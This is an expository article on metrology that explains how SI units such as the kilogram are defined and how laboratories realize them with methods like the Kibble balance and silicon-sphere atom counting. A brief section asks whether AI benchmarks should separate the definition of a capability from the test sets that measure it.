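# Defining a unit and realizing it: how metrology separates the two, and whether AI evaluation should

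## What it means to define a unit and to realize it

Metrology, the science of measurement and its application, exists largely so that a kilogram of coffee in Lima is the same amount as a kilogram in Oslo. This requires a definition, which is an agreed statement of what one kilogram is, and realizations, which are experiments that produce an object of known mass, with a stated uncertainty. For more than a century there was little need to distinguish the two for the kilogram, because the definition named a metal cylinder near Paris and that cylinder was also the realization. On 20 May 2019, new definitions took effect across the International System of Units (the SI, the modern metric system). They fix the numerical values of seven constants, including the speed of light, and laboratories work out how to get from a constant to a usable standard.

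### The basic vocabulary

Metrologists share a dictionary, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organizations, writes it, and one of the eight, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), reissued the third edition as *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). A *quantity*, in that edition, is a property whose magnitude one can express as a number and a reference: the mass of a bag of coffee, say. The reference is usually a unit, though for some quantities, such as the hardness of steel, it can be a measurement procedure. A *unit* is itself a quantity, one that people have agreed to compare all others of its kind with. The litre on a milk carton is an example. The value of a quantity is then a product:

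value = number × unit

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes the official description of the SI, *The International System of Units* (2019), usually called the SI Brochure. It gives the example of a particle moving at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. Changing the unit changes the number but not the speed.

The *measurand* is the quantity that somebody intends to measure. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the VIM, stresses the intention because it obliges analysts to think clearly about what they are going to measure and to state it with the result. For a carpenter, "the length of this steel rod" is a sufficient description. But steel grows by roughly 12 micrometres per metre for each degree of warming, so a machinist who works to the micrometre must also specify the temperature to identify a single length.

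*Measurement uncertainty* is the stated spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. If a bathroom scale shows 70.0 kg, the person's actual mass may be anywhere from 69.5 to 70.5 kg. Metrologists often express the spread as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty, and divide it by the measured value to get the relative standard uncertainty.

Some of the spread does not come from the instrument. Most people are around a centimetre taller when they get up than at bedtime, so "her height", with no time of day specified, is not defined to much better than a centimetre, however good the ruler is. This is *definitional uncertainty*, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand, and adds that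 any change in the detail leads to a different definitional uncertainty. Reducing it requires defining the measurand in more detail.

A *measurement standard* is an object or apparatus with a stated value and uncertainty that serves as a reference, such as a market inspector's steel weight. A high-precision example in JCGM's *[VIM3] 5.1 measurement standard* is a 1 kg mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms. English also uses "standard" for a written specification, whereas French calls the weight an *étalon* and the document a *norme*. *Calibration* is the comparison of an instrument with a known value. For example, the inspector puts the 1 kg weight on a grocer's scale, reads 1.002 kg, and records that the scale shows 2 g too much at that load. JCGM notes that comparing two standards can also count as calibration if the purpose is to check one of them and, where necessary, correct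 its value.

A measurement result has *traceability*, as JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability* defines it, if it can be related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. The mass on the grocer's label is traceable if the inspector holds a certificate for the weight, the laboratory that issued the certificate holds one for its own weight, and so on up to a laboratory that realizes the kilogram. The uncertainty grows with each step down the chain. If a standard has a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms, and comparing the next weight with it contributes an independent 4 micrograms, the next weight has a standard uncertainty of √(3² + 4²) = 5 micrograms. JCGM allows the reference at the top of the chain to be the definition of a unit, but only "through its practical realization", since a weight cannot be compared directly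 with a written definition.

Metrology's dictionary is being revised, and the definition of its most used term, measurement uncertainty, is in dispute. One proposal for the fourth edition would define it as the "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement" rather than as a mathematical quantity. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. Of the 450 or so who gave an opinion, two thirds were in favour and half wanted more justification before forming a view, so the two groups evidently overlapped. The working group in charge of the vocabulary kept the old definition in its draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out for a vote that closed on 14 July 2026.

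### Who decides what

The institutions go back to the Metre Convention, which seventeen states signed in Paris on 20 May 1875. Delegates of the member states now meet, normally every four years, as the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), which adopts the definitions of the units. An international committee of eighteen people, the CIPM, submits proposals to the CGPM and supervises BIPM. Ten consultative committees, whose members are mostly metrology laboratories and specialized institutes, advise the CIPM on their own fields. They also describe the experimental methods by which a laboratory may realize a unit. These descriptions are called *mises en pratique*.

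National metrology institutes, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, realize the units. NIST leaves other organizations to establish the traceability of their own results to its standards or to other specified standards. BIPM, which has about 45 physicists and technicians in its laboratories near Paris, coordinates the worldwide system and carries out international comparisons of realizations.

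This division of labour separates defining a unit from realizing it. The BIPM keeps advice on realization out of the Brochure because new experiments may call for new advice at any time. A laboratory can therefore build a better apparatus without a vote of the General Conference.

### From one object to a constant of nature

When a unit is defined by an artefact (a manufactured object), BIPM treats definition and realization as equivalent. The kilogram worked this way until 2019. It was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder, so that mass was exactly one kilogram, with no uncertainty. If the cylinder had been chipped, its mass would still have been one kilogram by definition, and the mass of everything else, expressed in kilograms, would have increased slightly. BIPM grants that an artefact definition is simple and clear, but objects that artefacts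 involve the risk of loss, damage or change.

Metrologists have used several kinds of definition that make a unit less dependent on a particular object, and the SI before 2019 contained nearly all of them at once.

| What the definition names | Example | What a laboratory needs to realize the unit |
|---|---|---|
| One object | The kilogram until 2019 | That object; everyone else holds copies |
| A state of a substance | The kelvin until 2019: the triple point of water, where ice, liquid and vapour coexist | Very pure water in that state |
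| An idealized experiment | The ampere until 2019: the force between two conductors that carry current | An apparatus that physics links to that force |
| A property of one kind of atom | The second | Caesium-133 atoms, and corrections for whatever disturbs them |
| A constant of nature | The metre; the kilogram since 2019 | Any experiment that physics links to the constant |

BIPM argues that unless a unit is defined by a single object, laboratories can in principle realize it independently, at any place and time, and can adopt better realizations without redefining it. Its example is the metre, which was defined first by an artefact, then by the radiation of an atomic transition, and then by a fixed value for the speed of light. BIPM cites the advantages seen in this history as the reason for defining all units by constants. In the Brochure's words, using a constant "disconnects definition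 from realization".

That wording comes from the August 2024 version. BIPM has since published version 4.01, in June 2026. Its announcement, *Updated SI Brochure clarifies the status of non-SI units* (2026), concerns units outside the SI and the layout of notes. BIPM's version table for the Brochure lists the same changes and the deletion of the index. For August 2025, it lists a new value for the dalton and an update on binary prefixes. None of the listed changes concerns how definition relates to realization.

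### How a number for h fixes the kilogram

The 2019 definition of the kilogram looks odd at first, because the Planck constant h is not a mass. It relates the energy of light to its frequency, and its unit is the joule second. But a joule second is the same thing as a kg m² s⁻¹, so the kilogram sits inside the unit of h, and the General Conference could reach it from there. It decreed that

h = 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹

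exactly. On the left stands a quantity that nature supplies and that the definition takes to be invariant. On the right stand a number, which the conference chose, and a unit. Since a value is a number times a unit, settling the quantity and the number leaves the unit only one size it can have. Solving for the kilogram gives

1 kg = (h / 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴) m⁻² s

which still contains the metre and the second. The second comes from the caesium frequency Δν, the frequency of the radiation that accompanies a jump between two particular energy levels of the caesium-133 atom: 1 s = 9 192 631 770 / Δν. The metre comes from the speed of light c, as the distance that light covers in 1/299 792 458 of a second. Putting both in yields

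1 kg = [299 792 458² / (6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ × 9 192 631 770)] × hΔν/c² ≈ 1.475 5214 × 10⁴⁰ hΔν/c²

In the last factor, hΔν is the energy of a single photon at the caesium frequency, and dividing by c² gives the equivalent mass. One kilogram is about 1.5 × 10⁴⁰ times that mass.

In its guidance on realizing the kilogram, BIPM writes that the definition implies no particular experiment, and that any method that derives a mass traceable to the defining constants could in principle be used. The committees designate some methods as primary, which means, among other things, that they can determine a mass without reference to another mass standard.

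The number chosen for h mattered to everyone who owned a weight, because a number one per cent larger would have made the kilogram about one per cent smaller. The conference chose a value that kept the new kilogram equal to the mass of the prototype to within a relative standard uncertainty of 1 × 10⁻⁸, or 10 micrograms in a kilogram, which was how well physicists knew h at the time.

The 2019 redefinition did change which quantities carry the uncertainty. The prototype's mass, which had been exact by definition, now has to be measured, and the Planck constant h, which physicists used to measure, has an exact value. Similarly, the temperature of the triple point of water had been 273.16 K by definition and became an experimental value. Its relative uncertainty when the definition changed was 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about a tenth of a millikelvin. The redefinition also had a practical benefit for small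 masses. Laboratories had to work up and down from the prototype's one kilogram, whereas a primary realization can now in principle start at any mass.

The arrangement relies on the equations that connect an experiment to h being correct, and on the constants not changing. BIPM addresses the second assumption in its discussion of the elementary charge e. Some theories predict that the fine-structure constant, which ties e to h and c, drifts over time, but experiments have put such tight limits on any drift that BIPM rules out an effect on foreseeable practical measurements. That conclusion seems fair for a weight or a voltmeter, and it rests on evidence, which nobody could have offered for the permanence of one cylinder. A more mundane problem, which a single defining object did not have, is that two laboratories that realize the kilogram separately can and do get different results, and somebody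 has to reconcile them.

### Separation comes in degrees

The seven constants do not all separate definition from realization equally well. BIPM describes h and c as properly fundamental because they affect all particles and fields in the same way, on every scale. The caesium frequency is a property of one kind of atom, and surrounding electromagnetic fields can shift it. The definition of the second therefore refers to an unperturbed atom, free even of the thermal radiation that room-temperature objects emit. No working clock contains such an atom, so clock operators estimate the shifts and correct for them. According to BIPM, h, c, e and the Boltzmann constant k disconnect definition and realization, whereas an atomic parameter such as the caesium frequency "specifies the reference".

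The difference becomes clear when somebody invents a better instrument. A laboratory that finds a new way to get from h to a mass can drop its old experiment and still realize the kilogram. Every realization of the second, however, must trace back to caesium. The CIPM has adopted spectral lines of other atoms, ions and molecules as secondary representations of the second, and laboratories can reproduce some of them more stably than the caesium line. But because caesium defines the hertz, nobody can state the frequencies of these lines in hertz with a smaller uncertainty than that with which caesium clocks realize the second. This limit will remain until the definition changes, and metrologists are preparing that change.

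Even so, caesium is a very different reference from a cylinder in a vault. Any caesium-133 atom will do, any well-equipped laboratory can get some, and nobody can lose or scratch the reference.

This also affects the kilogram slightly, because its formula contains Δν. The effect is negligible in practice because the caesium standard among JCGM's examples has a relative uncertainty of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, millions of times smaller than the kilogram's 1 × 10⁻⁸ when it was redefined in 2019.

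The luminous efficacy used to define the candela, the unit of luminous intensity, is even less like h. It relates the physical power of light to the response of a standard observer's eye. BIPM classes it as a technical constant, one that people can in principle choose freely and that can include physiological conventions. The constants that define units can therefore have rather little in common.

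### Three senses of "realization"

The word itself has a strict use and a loose one. In a note to its entry on measurement standards, JCGM lists three procedures that metrologists call realization:

- *Realization in the strict sense* produces the unit physically from its definition.
- *Reproduction* sets up a highly repeatable standard on some stable physical phenomenon without starting from the definition. JCGM's examples are stabilized lasers for the metre, the Josephson effect for the volt (a superconducting junction that converts a microwave frequency into a voltage) and the quantum Hall effect for the ohm.
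- *Adoption* takes an object and uses it as the standard, as metrologists did with the kilogram.

A reproduction of a unit can be extremely stable and still differ from the unit as defined. Two laboratories with good Josephson apparatus will agree closely, but their agreement alone does not show that either laboratory's volt matches the SI definition. In discussions of the SI, "realization" normally has the strict sense unless otherwise stated.

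JCGM wrote the note before 2019, and its examples have since changed category, although the hardware is the same. The Josephson voltage depends only on a frequency and on the constants h and e. Now that both constants are fixed, the apparatus that used to reproduce the volt realizes it from the definition. The prototype, which used to define the kilogram, is now a standard like any other, and its mass has to be measured.

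### The question for AI evaluation

People who evaluate AI systems also work with reference objects. A *test set* is a finite collection of tasks, or items, on which they run a system. A *benchmark* is a test set together with its scoring rule and, where its makers state them, the testing conditions. A *target task distribution* is the population of tasks, with their relative weights, about which an evaluation makes a claim, for example all the faults that users report in a certain kind of software. When a developer announces that a model solves 80 per cent of a benchmark, the figure describes those items, but readers tend to apply it more widely. If the test set defines the capability, as the cylinder defined the kilogram, then correcting a wrong answer in the key changes the capability itself. If evaluators specify the target task distribution first, each test set is one attempt to realize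 it, with its own uncertainty, and they can replace it with a better one. Metrologists have begun to consider related questions. JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and, according to JCGM, was convinced afterwards of the need for an AI terminology that both communities recognize. Should AI evaluation separate the definition of a capability from the test sets that measure it, and how far can it do so when no constant of nature fixes a distribution of tasks?

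## What a mise en pratique contains

*Mise en pratique* is French for "putting into practice". Each of the seven SI base units (the second, metre, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole and candela) has a mise en pratique, a document in which a consultative committee describes how a laboratory may realize the unit's definition. Together these documents form Appendix 2 of the SI Brochure. BIPM publishes this appendix only on its website, where the committees can revise it more often than print would allow. Brown (2025) remarks in *The updated mise en pratique for the definition of the mole* that people often overlook the documents' importance.

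### The kilogram document, part by part

BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021) is 14 pages long, including annexes. It begins with the definition of the kilogram and the meaning of "to realize a unit", which is to establish the value and uncertainty of a quantity of the same kind as the unit, in a way that is consistent with the definition.

The next part sets out the traceability chain. A laboratory uses a primary method to determine an object's mass directly from the Planck constant h, which makes the object a *primary mass standard*. Other weights become *secondary mass standards* when they are compared with it. The market inspector's steel weight is several comparisons further down the chain.

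BIPM then describes two primary methods, each with a relative uncertainty of a few parts in 10⁸. One uses the Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and the other counts the atoms in a sphere of silicon.

The part on dissemination, which means passing the unit on to everyone else, offers two routes. A national institute that realizes the kilogram may calibrate other people's weights against its own primary standards, provided it allows for any drift in the standards' mass since it last ran the experiment. BIPM also calibrates weights, using the average mass of a set of 1 kg artefacts that it keeps. Comparisons link this average to the national institutes' realizations. The artefacts are of various materials, and BIPM chose them to minimize known or suspected causes of instability.

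The last main part deals with continuity. When the definition changed in May 2019, every mass value traceable to the old prototype stayed the same but took on the prototype's new relative uncertainty of 1 × 10⁻⁸. If a laboratory had compared a one-kilogram weight with the prototype to within 3 micrograms, the weight's uncertainty rose to √(3² + 10²) ≈ 10.4 micrograms. The extra component was common to all weights, so it did not affect comparisons between them. BIPM still stores the prototype and its six official copies under the old conditions, because tracking their mass over the years may show how stable the prototype is relative to the constants of nature.

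According to one annex, a laboratory that realizes the kilogram has to show that its apparatus still works. Physicists who used the same apparatus to measure h did not have to keep doing this, because a good result remained useful even if nobody repeated the experiment. BIPM does not expect laboratories to repeat the full experiment every time. For a silicon sphere, it suggests periodic checks of the volume and surface layers, and estimates that these take a few weeks. For a Kibble balance, operators need to confirm the alignment and the calibration of the instruments that measure velocity, gravity, current and voltage.

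### Four criteria for a primary method

The BIPM defines a primary method in one sentence with four conditions, and the documents for the metre and the mole contain almost the same sentence.

The first condition, and the vaguest of the four, is that the method has "the highest metrological properties". It presumably excludes a method that is sound in principle but too coarse to start a calibration chain. It cannot require the smallest uncertainty yet achieved, because the mole document includes methods thousands of times less accurate than the best one.

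Second, people must be able to describe and understand completely how the method works. A thermistor, the small resistor inside many digital thermometers, fails this condition even if its readings are extremely repeatable. Its resistance falls as it warms, but theory does not predict the curve closely enough, so manufacturers fit the curve to measured points.

The third condition is a complete uncertainty statement in SI units. This excludes an experiment with a disturbance that nobody can quantify. For example, even if a Kibble balance gives a perfectly steady reading, its operators cannot tell how far off the reading may be if they have no idea how much a slight tilt of the coil changes the force.

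Finally, the method must not require a reference standard of the same quantity. For mass, this excludes all ordinary weighing, however precise, because a balance compares one mass with another. Standards of other quantities are acceptable, and a Kibble balance depends on several, including those for voltage, resistance and length. Without this condition, every mass would get its value from another mass, and the chain would have no beginning.

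### Why the list of methods is open

BIPM describes two methods for realizing the kilogram. It says they are the easiest to implement or give the smallest uncertainties, and that the mass committee officially recognizes them as primary. Other methods are allowed, since the definition leaves the choice of experiment open.

If the committee closed the list, it would in effect add to the definition, because the kilogram would then be whatever the two approved experiments produce. BIPM mentions other candidates, such as the joule balance and the volt balance, and thinks somebody may well perfect them. It also leaves room for primary methods at masses other than 1 kg. A laboratory can use a new method without waiting for a new edition, but it has to persuade the committee before the method is officially recognized.

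### Why the old kilogram needed less than a page

The platinum-iridium kilogram also had a mise en pratique. It was less than a page long, according to *The mise en pratique of the (new) definition of the kilogram (mep-kg)*, a presentation by the president of the mass committee (Richard, 2016). *Foundation for the redefinition of the kilogram* (Richard et al., 2016) gives its length as fewer than 300 words, compared with 18 pages for the draft of the new one.

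In those few words, the committee recalled the definition and specified that the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram immediately after a prescribed cleaning and washing. The washing removed surface contamination, which built up at a rate of about a microgram a year. Laboratories could compare the prototype with another cylinder of the same alloy to about 1 part in 10⁹. The uncertainty was ten times larger for a stainless steel weight because of air buoyancy. A steel kilogram displaces roughly 80 cubic centimetres more air than a platinum-iridium one, and that air has a mass of nearly 100 milligrams. To know the steel weight to 10 micrograms, a laboratory has to know the buoyancy correction to about one part in 10,000. For weights larger or smaller than a kilogram, the committee referred only to "a conceptually simple procedure".

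The text could be so short because, as Richard notes, the prototype was itself the primary realization of the kilogram, so metrologists only had to clean it and compare other weights with it. A fixed value of h provides no such object. Richard et al. point out that it does not specify how to realize a unit of mass from measurements of length and time, which makes the new document "above all a recipe".

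The assumptions behind the sentence about cleaning also show the weakness of the old definition. The size of the kilogram depended, very slightly, on how someone in Sèvres washed the metal cylinder that defined it, and the sentence presumably assumes that washing removes the dirt and none of the metal.

The new definition does not logically depend on the mise en pratique, but the mass committee refused to accept one without the other. In 2005, the president of the Consultative Committee for Units and four co-authors proposed redefining the kilogram immediately. Working metrologists would have kept using the prototype, with its mass taken by convention to be exactly 1 kg. The proposal was immediately controversial. At the time, the results of the two experimental methods differed by nearly one part in a million. In 2013 the mass committee set conditions for a redefinition, including that laboratories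 first validate the procedures in the mise en pratique. The first draft of the mise en pratique dates from June 2010, almost nine years before the definition took effect.

### The metre, from the Moon to the atom

The metre document has to cover a far greater range of sizes. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the metre in the SI* (2019) starts from the equation

l = c × Δt

where l is a length, c the speed of light in vacuum and Δt the time that light takes to travel the length. It contains two primary methods, which differ in how they measure the time.

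The direct method times a pulse of light. A beam splitter sends part of the pulse down a short reference path and the rest to a distant mirror, and the length is half the speed of light multiplied by the delay between the two returns. Astronomers measure the distance to the Moon this way. The method works poorly over tabletop distances because measuring one metre to the nearest millimetre requires timing to about 3 picoseconds.

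For lengths below a few metres, and for the highest accuracy in general, BIPM prefers interferometry, which measures the travel time indirectly. Two beams of single-coloured light, one from a fixed mirror and one from a movable mirror, overlap on a detector. The signal rises and falls once each time the mirror moves by half a wavelength. If it does so N times, the mirror has moved by

l = N × λ/2, with λ = c / (n f)

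where λ is the wavelength, f the frequency of the light and n the refractive index of the air. With the red light of a helium-neon laser, which has a wavelength of 633 nanometres, a metre corresponds to about 3.16 million cycles. Anyone who forgets about the air will be wrong by some 0.27 mm per metre.

A laboratory can measure the frequency itself or take it from a list of recommended values that the CIPM maintains. If it relies on the list, it generally has to take part in an international comparison at least every ten years. At the committee's October 2024 meeting, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) showed how software can download the recommended data for a laser, according to BIPM's *Consultative Committee for Length (CCL) Report of the 19th meeting*. NPL has built this feature into one of its lasers.

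Interferometry with visible light is difficult at the nanometre scale. A few nanometres are a small fraction of one cycle, so the instrument has to subdivide the cycle, and stray reflections and leaks between polarized beams distort the cycle. The resulting error is typically about 0.1 nanometres, according to BIPM's *Realization of the SI metre using silicon lattice parameter and x-ray interferometry* (2022). This error is harmless when someone is measuring a steel block, but it is about half the distance between neighbouring planes of atoms in silicon. Light of a shorter wavelength would not help much, because the shortest recommended wavelength is still 237 nanometres.

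Silicon itself provides a finer ruler. In the orientation that metrologists use, its planes of atoms lie 0.192 nanometres apart. An X-ray interferometer consists of three thin parallel slices machined from one silicon crystal. Each time an actuator moves the third slice sideways by one plane spacing, the intensity of the X-rays behind it goes through one full cycle. The operator can therefore measure the movement by counting planes of atoms, and the wavelength of the X-rays does not matter. The range is only a few micrometres. Laboratories also use the silicon lattice to calibrate the magnification of electron microscopes, and surface steps one atom high to calibrate height measurements.

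Until the 1990s, metrology institutes measured the lattice spacing mainly to determine the Avogadro constant, in support of mass metrology. By then they knew the spacing well enough for institutes in Britain, Germany and Italy to use it as a standard of length. The length committee approved its inclusion in the metre document in 2018, partly for fear that industry would adopt references outside the SI if the SI offered none at this scale.

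The committee classes silicon as a secondary method. It could hardly meet the fourth criterion, because somebody first had to measure its lattice spacing in metres. Silicon is also a less universal reference than the speed of light, because it depends on a material. The agreed value for the spacing has a relative standard uncertainty of 1.67 × 10⁻⁸ and applies to an ideal, pure crystal at 22.5 °C in vacuum. In one well-studied real crystal, carbon impurities alone shrink the spacing by a fraction of 1.75 × 10⁻⁸, though this hardly matters to a chip manufacturer measuring a few nanometres. BIPM issued new versions of both the metre document and the guidance on X-ray interferometry in 2026.

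### The mole

The mole is the unit chemists use to count very large numbers of atoms or molecules. Since 2019, one mole has been exactly 6.022 140 76 × 10²³ of them. Before that, it was the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon-12.

The most accurate realization in BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the mole in the SI* (2019) uses the same kind of silicon sphere used to realize the kilogram. The laboratory works out how many atoms the sphere contains and divides by the Avogadro constant. The result has a relative uncertainty below 2 × 10⁻⁸. In everyday work, chemists weigh a sample of known purity and divide by the mass of one mole, which for water is about 18 grams. For a very pure gas or metal, this can be accurate to about 1 part in 10⁶. For most organic compounds, the limit is nearer 1 part in 10⁴ because chemists know the purity less well than the mass.

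Two more methods serve particular substances. For a gas, a laboratory can measure pressure p, volume V and temperature T and, apart from small corrections, obtain the amount of substance n from

pV = nRT

where R is the molar gas constant. In electrolysis, it measures the electric charge that has passed through a solution and divides by the charge that one mole of the ions carries. Both methods were already in the document that BIPM published for the previous definition, so they survived the change. The gas method even gained from it. R used to have a relative uncertainty of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which limited the result however good the pressure gauge was, and now its value is exact.

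The BIPM published version 2 of the mole document in 2025. Brown's *Report of the ad-hoc Working Group on the mole* lists the significant changes, which are modest. The working group tidied the terminology, expanded the section on electrolysis, and clarified that the silicon sphere gives the smallest uncertainty only for samples of visible size, since counting a small number of atoms could in theory do better. The dalton, a unit of atomic mass equal to a twelfth of the mass of a carbon-12 atom, received a new value in kilograms because physicists had revised their best estimate of the fine-structure constant. Brown adds that nobody is suggesting the constant itself has changed. A mise en pratique still contains measured values like this one, so it can go out of date even when the definition stays the same.

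### The seven documents

The dates in this table are those in BIPM's index. The entry for the metre follows the 2019 edition.

| Unit | Current document | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2019 | Caesium clocks; other recommended atomic frequencies as secondary representations |
| Metre | 2026 | Travel time of light; interferometry; silicon lattice spacing for nanometre lengths (secondary) |
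| Kilogram | 2021 | Kibble balance; counting the atoms in a silicon sphere |
| Ampere | 2019 | Voltage divided by resistance, using quantum standards for both; counting single electrons; charging a capacitor |
| Kelvin | 2019 | Speed of sound in a gas; thermal radiation; electrical noise; agreed temperature scales for routine calibration |
| Mole | 2025 | Counting the atoms in a silicon sphere; weighing a pure substance; gas equation; electrolysis |
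| Candela | 2021 | Detectors or sources of known optical power, weighted by the response of a standard eye |

### What the documents leave to others

A mise en pratique does not certify laboratories. Anyone can download the kilogram document, build a Kibble balance and claim to have realized the unit. A separate agreement, the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, governs whether other countries accept the resulting certificates. Under it, national institutes recognize one another's calibrations. For a mass calibration to qualify, BIPM requires traceability to an institute that has taken part in the key comparison of kilogram realizations and has an approved entry for the service.

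A shared recipe also doesn't guarantee that two laboratories will get the same answer, because each has its own magnet or crystal, alignment and undiscovered errors. BIPM acknowledges this in a footnote to the kilogram document, where it explains that national institutes that realize the kilogram use a consensus value until the scatter of their individual results is compatible with the uncertainties they claim. BIPM's *Annual Review 2025* describes the third key comparison as a huge step toward full implementation of the new definition, which had by then been in force for six years.

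## Two independent ways to realize the kilogram

National institutes now use both primary methods for the kilogram, the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest international comparison, among ten institutes. Six used Kibble balances, three used silicon spheres, and China's National Institute of Metrology used a joule balance, a variant of the Kibble balance. The institutes claimed standard uncertainties of about 12 to 57 micrograms for a one-kilogram standard.

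### The Kibble balance

Bryan Kibble, a metrologist at NPL, published the idea in 1976. A coil of wire hangs from one side of a balance, in the field of a strong magnet, and the object to be weighed sits on a pan on the same side. The measurement has two modes.

In weighing mode, the operators pass a current through the coil and adjust it until the electromagnetic force exactly supports the object:

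mg = IBl

Here m is the object's mass, g the local acceleration of gravity, I the current, B the strength of the magnetic field at the wire (its flux density) and l the length of the wire. This equation is not enough to find m, because nobody can measure Bl directly to a few parts in 10⁸. The wire can be more than a kilometre long, and the field varies along it. *Details of the 1998 Watt Balance Experiment Determining the Planck Constant* (Steiner, Newell and Williams, 2005) credits Kibble with seeing that a second mode removes the need to calculate the field.

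In moving mode, the operators take the object off, switch off the current and move the same coil vertically through the same field at a speed v. The motion induces a voltage U between the ends of the wire:

U = vBl

Both equations contain Bl, so it drops out when one is divided by the other:

mgv = UI

Suppose m = 1 kg, g = 9.81 m/s², v = 2 mm/s and Bl = 500 T·m (tesla metres). Supporting the kilogram takes 9.81 newtons, so the current is 9.81/500 A = 19.62 mA. Moving the coil at 2 mm/s gives 0.002 × 500 = 1 V. The electrical side of the equation is 1 V × 19.62 mA = 19.62 mW, and the mechanical side is 1 × 9.81 × 0.002 W, which is also 19.62 mW.

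These 19.62 milliwatts never flow in the apparatus. The coil stands still in weighing mode and carries no current in moving mode, which is why BIPM calls the powers "virtual". For the same reason, heat lost in the wire does not enter the equation, although it can cause errors by warming the magnet.

The values in a real balance are similar. *Measurement of the Planck constant* (Haddad, Seifert and colleagues, 2017) describes NIST-4, the fourth balance of this kind at NIST. Its coil moves at about 1 mm/s and produces 0.68 V. A counterweight of about half a kilogram hangs on the other side, so the coil pulls down when the pan is empty and pushes up when the kilogram is on it. The current is therefore only 6.9 mA, and it reverses between the two weighings, which cancels some magnetic errors. The operators alternate between 17 weighings and groups of 30 coil sweeps, and a typical run lasts about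 a day.

### From volts and ohms to the Planck constant

So far the Planck constant h has not appeared. It enters through the standards for voltage and resistance.

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. Microwaves of frequency f make it produce voltage steps of exactly f/K_J, where K_J = 2e/h is the Josephson constant and e the elementary charge. At 75 GHz, one step is about 155 microvolts, so an array needs about 6,448 junctions to produce one volt. The voltage to be measured is rarely a whole number of steps, so a voltmeter measures the small remainder.

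The quantum Hall effect does the same for resistance. In a strong magnetic field and at very low temperature, a thin layer of electrons has a resistance equal to the von Klitzing constant, R_K = h/e² (about 25,813 ohms), divided by a whole number. A laboratory compares an ordinary resistor with such a device and expresses the resistor's value as R = rR_K, where r is a plain number. For a 100-ohm resistor, r is about 0.003874.

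To measure the current, the operators send it through the resistor and measure the voltage across it. If this voltage corresponds to n₁ Josephson steps and the voltage in moving mode to n₂ steps, then

UI = (n₂ f / K_J) × (n₁ f / K_J) / (r R_K)

K_J²R_K equals 4/h, because the elementary charge cancels. Setting UI equal to mgv and solving for the mass gives

m = h b f² / (4gv), with b = n₁n₂ / r

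The example of the 1 kg mass works out as follows. A current of 19.62 mA through 100 ohms produces 1.962 V, or about 12,651 steps at 75 GHz, and the moving coil's 1 V is 6,448 steps. This makes b about 2.106 × 10¹⁰, and

m = (6.626 × 10⁻³⁴ × 2.106 × 10¹⁰ × (7.5 × 10¹⁰)²) / (4 × 9.81 × 0.002) ≈ 1.00 kg

The formula contains no other mass. Its inputs are a frequency, some counted steps, a ratio of resistances, an acceleration and a speed, all of which laboratories can trace to the second, the metre and the fixed constants.

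### What limits a Kibble balance

A microgram is one part in 10⁹ of a kilogram, so the relative uncertainties of a 1 kg measurement convert easily into mass. Haddad and colleagues published a full list of these uncertainties for NIST-4, based on 1,174 sets of measurements over 16 months.

| Source of uncertainty in NIST-4 (2017) | Micrograms in 1 kg |
|---|---|
| Electrical measurements | 6.2 |
| Mass of the test weights | 6.1 |
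| Fit to the coil's voltage profile | 5.0 |
| Mechanics of the balance | 5.0 |
| Alignment, gravity, random scatter and the rest, combined | 7.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

The second entry arose mostly because NIST was then using the balance to measure h, which required test weights of known mass. Now that h is fixed and the mass is the result, most of this entry should disappear. But a calibration cannot take 16 months. Haddad and colleagues estimated a total uncertainty of 25 micrograms for one day of measurement and less than 20 for four days.

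To keep gravity's contribution to the uncertainty down to 4.3 micrograms, the operators measure g with a gravimeter and correct it for the tides of the Sun and Moon, air pressure, the motion of the Earth's poles and the height of the test mass. The list of uncertainties includes 2 micrograms for the local water table. For a balance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, *A Determination of the Local Gravitational Acceleration* (2024) gives an uncertainty equivalent to about 2.8 micrograms in a kilogram.

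A more basic requirement is that Bl be the same in both modes. The weighing current produces its own magnetic field, which can slightly change the magnet. In 2016, NIST corrected its result for this effect by 17.5 parts in 10⁹, with an uncertainty almost as large. Because the effect grows with the square of the current, it should be four times as large with two platinum-iridium kilograms on the pan as with one. The team later stacked two on the pan, saw no change, and reduced the correction to 1.4 parts in 10⁹.

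In the latest comparison, NIST claimed an uncertainty of about 14 micrograms for each of its two travelling standards. According to Stock and colleagues, it had reduced its "dark uncertainty", an allowance for scatter that the known causes do not explain, from 24.3 to 8.8 parts in 10⁹. Canada's National Research Council (NRC) had the smallest total uncertainty, about 12 micrograms, even though its quantum Hall system was broken during the 2024 measurement. The team had to predict the value of its resistor from past calibrations, which contributed 14 parts in 10⁹ to a total of 17. After the repair, a second measurement in 2025 had a total of 12.3 parts in 10⁹.

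### Counting the atoms in a silicon sphere

The other method, X-ray crystal density (XRCD), treats a kilogram as a very large number of identical atoms. Nobody has to count them one at a time, because a crystal repeats the same arrangement throughout. Andreas, Azuma and colleagues (2010), in *An accurate determination of the Avogadro constant by counting the atoms*, compare crystallization to a "low noise amplifier" because it lets researchers determine atomic spacing by measuring large objects.

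Silicon atoms form a pattern of tiny cubes, with eight atoms to each. If V is the volume of the sphere and a the edge of one cube, known as the lattice parameter, the number of atoms is

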